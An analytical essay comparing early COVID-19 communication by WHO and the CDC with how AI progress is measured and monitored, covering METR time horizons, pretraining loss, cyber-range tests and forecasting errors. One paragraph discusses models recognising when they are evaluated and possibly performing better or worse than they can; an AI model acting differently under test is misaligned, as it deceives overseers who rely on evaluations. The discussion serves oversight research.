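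There were good reasons to doubt that masks worked. Trials in American university residences had suggested that masks might reduce flu-like illness, but found no effect on laboratory-confirmed influenza. Later evidence supports a modest benefit at most. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of more than 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. In villages where the researchers promoted surgical masks, about 11 per cent fewer people had symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test. The result for cloth masks was too uncertain to show a benefit. Adams was therefore too sure that masks did nothing, but the evidence didn't support promises of strong protection from cloth masks either.

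When WHO published the June advice, its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called it "an update of what we have been saying for months", according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO issues clear recommendations supporting mask use in the general public*. He meant that masks should only ever be part of a wider strategy, which WHO had said consistently. But WHO was now advising healthy people to wear them, which was the important change. The document listed its main changes on the first page, and Tedros could easily have acknowledged them too.

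### Airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 WHO posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on Twitter. WHO's *FACT CHECK* (2020) said that the droplets people cough out are too heavy to hang in the air, and told the public to stay a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands.

The tweet stated as a capitalised fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, but WHO's scientists treated the question as open. *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief first published on 27 March and revised two days later, accepted that airborne spread might be possible during hospital procedures such as putting a tube into a patient's airway. It called for more research on the air in ordinary patient rooms. It also acknowledged that the CDC and its European counterpart advised airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients.

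The brief relied partly on an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases in which "airborne transmission was not reported". That was some evidence against a virus that regularly infects people far away, as measles does, but it was very little evidence about close-range spread through aerosols, the tiny particles that float in the air. Aerosols are most concentrated near the person breathing them out, so they too would mostly infect close contacts. A record of mostly close-contact infections is therefore about as likely if the virus spreads through aerosols as if it spreads through larger droplets. The likelihood ratio is near 1, so the record should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether aerosols were spreading the virus at close range.

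WHO also demanded stronger evidence for aerosols than for other routes. It discounted an experiment in which the virus lasted three hours in airborne particles, because a machine had produced them and not a human cough. Yet it told people they could catch the virus from surfaces. In July, WHO objected that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain outbreaks at choir practices and in restaurants (KPBS, 2020). The objection was correct, but aerosols could equally explain many infections that WHO attributed to droplets.

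*Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of WHO's public statements, shows that the wording changed gradually. The last row is from a later WHO report.

| Date | WHO's public position on spread through the air |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread can occur in such rooms |
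| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay suspended or travel more than a metre |
| 23 December 2021 | First use of "airborne" for this kind of spread |
| April 2024 | "Airborne" covers inhaling infectious particles at short or long range |

The changes of July and October 2020 were honest updates, since reports of indoor outbreaks had accumulated by then. It is harder to find a discovery that explains why the word "airborne" did not appear until WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021), 21 months after the tweet. That page also advised people to open windows, which costs nothing and would have been useful advice from the beginning.

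Part of the explanation is that specialists used the word "airborne" differently. Under WHO's definition of March 2020, airborne spread meant particles smaller than 5 micrometres carrying infection further than a metre. An official using that definition could think the tweet was accurate, while an ordinary reader would conclude that the air in a crowded room was safe. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) accepts that the differing terms may have contributed to confusion. It drops the size limit and distinguishes two forms of spread through the air, inhaling particles and having them land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. The CDC and three other public health agencies agreed to the terms. The agreement covered only terminology, and WHO wanted more research before changing its guidance on protection.

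Supplies may have mattered here too. If the virus was airborne, health workers would need respirators, which were scarcer than medical masks. WHO's June guidance lists availability and cost among the factors its experts considered when they decided to keep recommending medical masks for routine care. The CDC and the European agency had handled the same shortage more openly. They recommended airborne precautions but accepted medical masks if respirators ran out, which allowed them to ration equipment without denying a risk.

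Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* (2022) that WHO sees its job as certifying the scientific consensus, so it will always lag behind when knowledge is changing quickly. The engineers who understood aerosols were not part of that consensus. He also thinks WHO feared being accused of alarmism again, as it was after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. These are one expert's interpretations, though he and his colleague Jody Lanard know the organisation well. Lanard drafted WHO's outbreak communication guidelines in 2005, and Sandman reports that member states adopted five of the six guidelines in the draft but rejected the one about acknowledging and apologising for mistakes.

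Sandman partly defends WHO's slowness, because promoting minority opinions probably isn't its role. He is much more critical of how it presented changes to its advice. WHO often rewrote a web page at the same address, and only a new date showed that the advice had changed. This was entirely avoidable, and it gave people who had read the old page no reason to look again. Anyone who did notice the change could reasonably suspect that WHO was hiding it.

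*How Covid-19 spreads*, by Greenhalgh and colleagues, argues that inaccurate early accounts of transmission led to a flawed policy response with tragic consequences. It is hard to say how many infections better wording would have prevented, because governments were also closing the crowded indoor places where aerosols matter most.

### "The risk is low"

CDC's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Summary* (2020), dated 25 February, rated the potential threat to the United States as high and the immediate risk to the general public as low. In another summary from the period, the CDC raised the threat to "very high" and considered a pandemic likely, but still rated the immediate risk as low. Both ratings could be correct because the threat rating was about the future and the risk rating was about that day, but readers had to notice the word "immediate" to see the difference.

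Some people evidently took official statements of low risk as a forecast. On 3 March 2020, *CDC Prepares For Local US Coronavirus Transmission*, an article in the trade publication ContagionLive, told medical readers that the risk was still low and that the CDC was preparing for a "hypothetical future". The Public Affairs Council, an American professional association, published Sandman's view that company leaders had paid far too much attention to official claims of low risk. Neither source measured what the public understood, so it is plausible but unproven that the public heard a forecast.

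With exponential growth, a rating of "low" expires quickly. Suppose a person's chance of catching the virus today is 1 in a million, and that he would start taking precautions at 1 in 10,000. The risk has to grow 100-fold, which takes log2(100), or about 6.6 doublings:

T = 3 days: 3 × 6.6 ≈ 20 days

T = 6 days: 6 × 6.6 ≈ 40 days

With the faster growth, if infections take nine days to appear in the data, he has only 11 days between the first sign of trouble and when he would want to act. An agency that calls a risk low should therefore also say until what date it expects the risk to stay low.

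The CDC did warn people about the future, and its briefing on 25 February was a good example of an honest update. The CDC (2020) told reporters that spread within American communities was no longer a question of if, but of when. Nancy Messonnier, who led its work on respiratory diseases, had told her children that morning that they were not at risk yet but that the family should prepare for significant disruption. She described the remaining uncertainty and warned that advice would change. When a reporter asked about her more serious tone, she pointed to the past week's outbreaks in other countries.

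Her avoidable error was saying that there was "no spread in the community". All 14 confirmed cases were travellers or their close contacts, but she said in the same briefing that testing still focused on those groups. It would have been accurate to say that the CDC had not detected any community spread and had hardly looked for it.

*Effective COVID-19 Crisis Communication*, a guide on Sandman's website, calls over-reassurance probably the most common mistake officials make in a crisis and warns that it usually backfires. Some of the guide's principles can be tested, but it acknowledges that not all of them are supported by hard evidence.

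### Surveys and experiments on trust

Americans lost confidence in scientists during the pandemic. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Pew Research Center, 2024) found that 87 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in them in April 2020, 73 per cent in October 2023 and 76 per cent a year later. The reversals may have contributed. *Trust in US Federal, State, and Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2022 survey of 4,208 American adults, in which people with less trust in the agencies mainly blamed political influence and inconsistent recommendations.

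People's stated reasons for distrusting the CDC don't show how much damage the reversals did, because someone who already disliked the agency for political reasons might cite its changes of advice as a more respectable justification. Many people also still trusted scientists. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people and found moderately high trust in most countries, although a single survey can't show whether trust had fallen.

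Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Some participants saw a plain figure, for example on unemployment or migration. Others saw the same figure with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true value could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Readers seem to take a range as a sign that someone has measured the uncertainty, whereas a vague caveat leaves them to guess how large it is.

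In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague reassurance about a vaccine or specific information, which was favourable or unfavourable. Openness about the drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. An agency that is open about bad news may therefore see compliance fall immediately and benefit only later.

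Other results give less support for being open about uncertainty. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts, and playing it down could raise support for policies in the short term. But that gain could shrink or turn into a loss of trust when projections later had to be reversed.

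A smaller British trial directly tested what happens to trust when a confident statement turns out to be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues showed 328 adults a government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines that was either certain or openly uncertain, then gave them information that conflicted with it. The conflicting information reduced trust more among those who had read the certain version.

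Contradictory advice can also affect how people respond to advice on other subjects. *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information on Responses to Subsequent Unrelated Health Messages* (Nagler, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans who had read conflicting health stories were afterwards less receptive to health campaigns on undisputed topics.

These findings are easier to reconcile if an agency considers how likely it is to change its mind. Let u be the trust it loses by admitting uncertainty now, v the additional trust it loses if it has to withdraw a confident statement, and q the probability of having to do so. Admitting uncertainty is better when

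q > u/v

If withdrawing a statement does five times as much damage as including a caveat, an agency should include the caveat whenever it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of a reversal. Nobody has measured that ratio in a real emergency, and the experiments mostly recorded reactions within minutes. But the chance of a reversal is high in the first weeks of a new threat. The advice on masks and the "low" rating both lasted only weeks after late February 2020, and WHO began to retreat from its statement on airborne spread within four months.

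### A rewritten announcement

The CDC could have made the following announcement on 25 February 2020. Its 90 per cent figure and two triggers are illustrative, but officials had the other figures at the time.

> We have confirmed 14 cases of COVID-19 in the United States, not counting people we brought home from abroad. We have tested very few people who had not travelled or met a known patient, so we don't know whether the virus is already spreading here. In other outbreaks, infections have doubled every three to seven days. At that speed, 100 infections would become about 50,000 in four to nine weeks. Your own risk is probably low today, but we don't expect it to stay low, and we will publish a new estimate on Friday. We think there is about a 90 per cent chance that the virus will spread widely in this country. We are much less sure how many people will become seriously ill. Hospitals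 may run short of medical masks, so we ask you to leave those for them. We don't yet know how well masks protect healthy people in public. If we find that people without symptoms often pass on the virus, we will recommend cloth coverings. If any county finds three patients with no known source of infection, we will advise people there to work from home and avoid large gatherings. If we test 1,000 patients with unexplained pneumonia across the country and none has the virus, we will lower our estimate of how far it has spread. Whenever our advice changes, we will say so at the top of this page and explain why.

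The first paragraph gives the current case count and the gap in testing, so that readers don't assume the 14 known cases are the only ones. Research by van der Bles and colleagues suggests that disclosing this gap reduces trust only slightly. It also supports giving the doubling time as a range and the confidence as a percentage, instead of writing that the situation is uncertain. Schonger and Sele found that people judge time more accurately than case numbers, so the paragraph expresses growth in weeks.

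The finding by Petersen and colleagues supports telling people plainly that the risk will probably rise and that many could become seriously ill. It also supports explaining the mask shortage separately from whether masks work, although the experiments were about vaccines. Some people would probably buy masks anyway, and the CDC would have to accept that or ask shops to limit sales.

Stating the conditions for changing the advice has the least direct evidence behind it. Batteux and colleagues showed that admitting uncertainty softens the effect of later contradictions, and Kreps and Kriner showed that reversals can cancel the gains from false confidence, but neither study tested a statement that named the conditions in advance. It is reasonable to expect such a statement to help, because a change looks less like a mistake when the agency has already described it. Readers can also see from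 the second trigger what would count as good news. If 1,000 tests find no cases, the true share of cases among such patients is very probably below 0.3 per cent (3/1,000). That would have been far better grounds for reassurance than 14 cases among travellers and their contacts.

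## How far AI risk resembles an epidemic

In an epidemic, the number of infections doubles repeatedly and is also a measure of harm, because every infection can make someone ill. AI risk has no equivalent measure, because the fastest-growing measurements describe what AI systems can do in tests, while harm depends on who uses the systems, for what purpose and against what defences. An AI monitoring body that ignored this difference might raise an alarm over a test score, or wait for casualties that come too late to be a useful warning.

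### How METR measures the time horizon

The best-known measurement of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the average time (a geometric mean) of the people who completed it. METR then runs an AI system six times on each task. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

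P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025). Those two points make b about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99 per cent horizon of half a minute. The 99 per cent horizon is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report one, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

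The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system takes to do it. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50 per cent in a 50 per cent horizon is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. On tasks of about its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelance contractor would be, so an employee who knew the project would often be faster.

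### How fast the time horizon is growing

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it reported that the horizon of leading systems had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Growth has since become faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models.

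In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

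The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizon. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the latest pace. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed doubling times by less than 10 per cent. If every horizon is off by the same factor, the doubling time is unchanged, as it is when a constant share of infections goes uncounted. The reanalysis could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make the error vary with task length and distort the doubling time too.

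Equal multiples of the horizon also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples of task length add roughly equal difficulty. Leading systems had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the small difference in difficulty below that length can't explain why growth has been faster since.

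### Pretraining loss and cyber tests

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on OpenAI's own code. In METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

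A trend can run seven times faster than before and still have a long doubling time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss (if the loss uses natural logarithms), so a yearly fall of 0.156 in loss reduces perplexity by about 14 per cent. At that rate, perplexity takes more than four years to halve. Small falls in loss may still bring large gains in ability, but the loss figures alone don't measure those gains.

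In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that the jump was a single catch-up, in which OpenAI applied two years of research at once after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If this is right, the line should flatten again within a few models. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should stay steep or get steeper. On 13 March 2020, SAGE faced the same choice between a shifted line and a steeper one.

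Loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, two earlier OpenAI models, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes did not break their trend when OpenAI's loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an earlier acceleration around the time models began to reason at length before answering, but only on three of its four measures.

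The UK AI Security Institute's tests are closer to a real danger. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a simulated network of a small, weakly defended company, and the institute then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these in every completed run. That range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never beat it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

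These results show very fast progress but give no growth rate. A range that every model fails, or that the newest models always beat, can't measure how quickly models are improving. METR (2026) had a similar problem in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

| Measurement | Recent change | What kind of growth |
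|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 per cent time horizon | Doubling about every 3.6 months | Exponential |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falling by 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 before February 2026 | Fast compared with its own past, but with no short doubling time |
| General capability scores | 127 for GPT-4o, 149 for o3 | Fast, on a scale whose units have no natural meaning |
| AI Security Institute cyber ranges | From a weakly defended network to a hardened one in eight months | Fast, with no measurable rate |

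### Where the comparison holds

Early levels look harmless in both cases. A system that could do one-minute tasks was no threat to computer networks, yet only about 11 doublings separate one minute from a 40-hour week. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes another 5.6 doublings, or about 40 months at METR's first estimate of the doubling time (7 months) and 20 months at its latest (3.6 months). A planner who used the first estimate would therefore expect to have twice as much time, much as SAGE did when it assumed a doubling time of six days instead of three.

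AI data also arrive late, but the lag is short compared with the doubling time. METR (2026) published its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 47 days after making them. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the lag factor is about 1.3, compared with 8 for COVID-19 cases confirmed in hospital. The true lag is longer, because developers can use a model internally before outsiders test it. Six months of private use would raise the factor to about 3. METR also skips some models, so its published figures don't always include the most capable one.

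Governments are a larger source of delay. Suppose a parliament takes two years to pass a law on AI:

T = 7 months: 2^(24/7) ≈ 11

T = 3.6 months: 2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100

An epidemic that doubles every 3 days grows a hundredfold in 20 days. So a government that needs two years to legislate on AI is about as slow, measured in doublings, as one that took nearly three weeks to respond to COVID-19 in March 2020. If danger rises with capability, waiting does more harm each month. But these figures measure growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete, and nobody knows how much damage each doubling adds.

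### Where the comparison breaks down

Capability differs from harm, as the AI Security Institute's own result illustrates. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model had its safeguards switched off, faced no security team and benefited from a setup error. The fastest of its 12 successful runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. This suggests that a skilled attack has become cheap under those conditions, but it does not show that attacks on real companies will grow as fast as test scores, because companies can detect intruders and repair weaknesses, and developers can refuse dangerous requests.

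Epidemics also produce a daily count of victims, even if it is a poor one. In March 2020 SAGE learned from hospital admissions that its doubling time was wrong. If a criminal uses AI to write a fraudulent email or find a software flaw, the victim often can't tell that AI was used, and no hospital records the case. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over powerful systems, might happen without a rising series of smaller ones first. An AI monitoring body therefore depends much more on measures of capability, and is less likely to discover that it has misread them.

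A virus spreads unless people stop it, whereas AI systems improve because companies pay for chips, staff and training. This should make AI easier to control, because a handful of known organisations could agree to halve its growth rate, which has never been possible in an epidemic. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warns that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit, since it does not account for reinforcement learning. Competition weakens the advantage, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

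The companies that build AI models also hold the best data on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help its competitors. That is a legitimate commercial reason, and Guinea's health ministry may also have had legitimate reasons for sharing only confirmed Ebola cases in 2014. But in both cases, outsiders had to judge a growing danger from incomplete data. WHO could at least learn about Guinea's patients from aid workers, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can measure its unreleased models without the company's permission.

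Unlike a virus, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or perform worse than it can. This is a bigger problem for tests of how safely a model behaves than for tests of whether it can break into a network, because success at a hard task is difficult to fake.

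Finally, experts don't agree on which reference class AI belongs to. In January 2020 they could argue over whether the new virus resembled SARS or influenza, but both were respiratory viruses with known histories. For AI, one expert may start from electricity and computers, which spread over decades and mostly did good, and another from nuclear weapons or the arrival of a more intelligent species. Two people with such different starting points can accept every measurement in the table above and still disagree widely about the danger.

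### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, make the best-known case for the electricity comparison in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve in months, but adoption depends on how fast people learn, companies reorganise and regulators gain confidence. Adoption is even slower in medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

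Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores measure usefulness. A model that passes a bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They cite an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI's effects follow its adoption, society will have time to notice problems and adapt. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks, and oppose drastic restrictions based on speculative dangers.

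Some evidence from 2026 supports them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included work that requires judgement, and that its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress in software may be a poor guide to progress in management or law.

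*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares test trends with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from capability scores gives an 80 per cent time horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

AI does perform worse on real work than on tests, but the gap is probably smaller than that. For GPT-5, the 50 per cent horizon was about 5.5 times the 80 per cent one. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent means about 7 hours at 80 per cent, which is 36 times OpenAI's figure. If the gap stayed constant, real work would reach today's test level after about five more doublings, roughly a year and a half later. A constant gap would delay the effects of AI without slowing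 their growth. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's own figures are less discouraging at a lower standard of reliability. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. If the agents' success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's does, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate grew 3.6-fold over that period, doubling in just under four months. The calculation is rough, because GPT-5's curve comes from different tasks. But it suggests that AI systems are improving quickly at real work while remaining unreliable, and most employers need reliability before they hand over a job.

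Slow adoption offers less protection against attackers who don't need AI to be reliable. A criminal who fails at nine companies and succeeds at the tenth has still made money, and doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first. This is a good answer for well-run companies, but a weaker one for hospitals and small firms with old software. Much depends on whether defenders adopt AI as fast as attackers do, which can't be measured on cyber ranges that have no defenders.

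AI companies are the other exception, because they adopt their own products first. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Adoption can therefore be fast in the industry that determines how quickly AI improves, even while it is slow in the wider economy.

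### Whether the trend will end or speed up

Growth in the time horizon will eventually stop, as all exponential growth does, but that doesn't mean it will stop at a safe level. An epidemic runs out of susceptible people. AI developers might run out of money, electricity, chips or tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR has considered fitting a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, but sees no sign of slowing in its data. It also points out that when only the early part of such a curve is visible, tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with early case counts.

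Growth could also become faster than exponential, which an epidemic in an ordinary population doesn't do for long. If better AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Let the next doubling take T, and each later one a fraction a of the one before it. The total time for all remaining doublings is then

T + aT + a²T + … = T / (1 − a)

If T is 3.6 months and each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, all the doublings together take 36 months, or about 7 months if each is half as long as the last. No real process can fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time, so the formula must fail somewhere, but it shows how quickly even a mild feedback can make an exponential forecast too slow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to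 superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. But a single period of doubled speed can't show that the speed will double again, and in METR's data up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a faster-than-exponential one.

The time-horizon measure may stop working before the trend ends. In an earlier essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) observes that a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks that several people could do at once. If AI systems can divide up such projects, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on much larger projects, and its measured horizon would greatly understate what it could do. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because even a well-organised project benefits from people who understand all of it.

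### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

People underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by eye, but AI forecasters usually work from trend lines and still make large errors. The most systematic evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). In 2025 it scored the forecasts that had come due. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and AI experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups were much too cautious, though the experts were less so. Four questions are a small sample, however, and because they cover related abilities, one unexpected advance can make all four forecasts wrong.

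The institute found a similar error in a 2025 study of biological risk. Most of the experts it surveyed expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 already had. The same experts estimated that this ability would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. They expected the capability years too late, but they thought that even with it, such an epidemic would remain unlikely in any given year.

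Individual forecasters have missed in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra expected a 50 per cent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance of it being below about 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week is at the top of her original range and well below her revised guess. In 2025 ryan_greenblatt had thought an 8-hour horizon by August was a real possibility, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that.

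| What forecasters expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025 | Far too low |
| AI matches top virologists on a troubleshooting test after 2030 (most experts) | o3 had matched them by 2025 | At least five years too late |
| 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 (Cotra, January 2026) | About 40 hours by November | Too low |
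| More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra, March 2026) | About 40 hours by November | Too high so far |
| 8-hour time horizon possible by August 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too high |
| 85% on a software benchmark by the end of August 2025 (*AI 2027*) | About 75% | Too high |

The last row concerns *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. A commenter in tdo's thread used the shortfall as evidence that the scenario was too fast. Fifteen months later, Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up at Anthropic had come several months earlier than in the scenario, while Naam considers the scenario wildly optimistic about real work. All three can be right because they are judging different things.

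The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of several hundred AI experts, but most of its questions concern 2027 to 2040, so nobody can score them yet. A good record of forecasting benchmarks also doesn't show whose judgment about danger to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who were more accurate on the questions that had come due were about as worried about long-term catastrophe as the others.

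## What AI monitors should measure, and when a measurement should trigger action

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, so an AI monitoring body can't plan around a predicted date for a dangerous capability. It has more control over how current its information is, how it reports growth, and what people agree in advance to do when a measurement reaches a certain level.

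### A lag budget

A lag budget adds up every delay between the day a capability first exists inside a company and the day somebody acts on it. Two of the delays in this table are based on published information. METR took 47 days to publish its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic (2026) has promised a Risk Report, its own assessment of how dangerous its models are, every three to six months. If the reports are six months apart, a finding waits three months on average for the next one. The other two delays are assumptions.

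| Stage | Length | Basis | Growth, T = 4 months | Growth, T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses the model before outsiders test it | 3 months | Assumption | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Outsiders test it and publish | 1.5 months | METR's 47 days | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Finding waits for the next scheduled report | 3 months | Half of Anthropic's longest interval | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
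| Government decides and acts | 4.5 months | Assumption | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Total | 12 months | | 8 times | 3.3 times |

The delays add up, so the growth factors multiply:

T = 4 months: 2^(12/4) = 8

T = 7 months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

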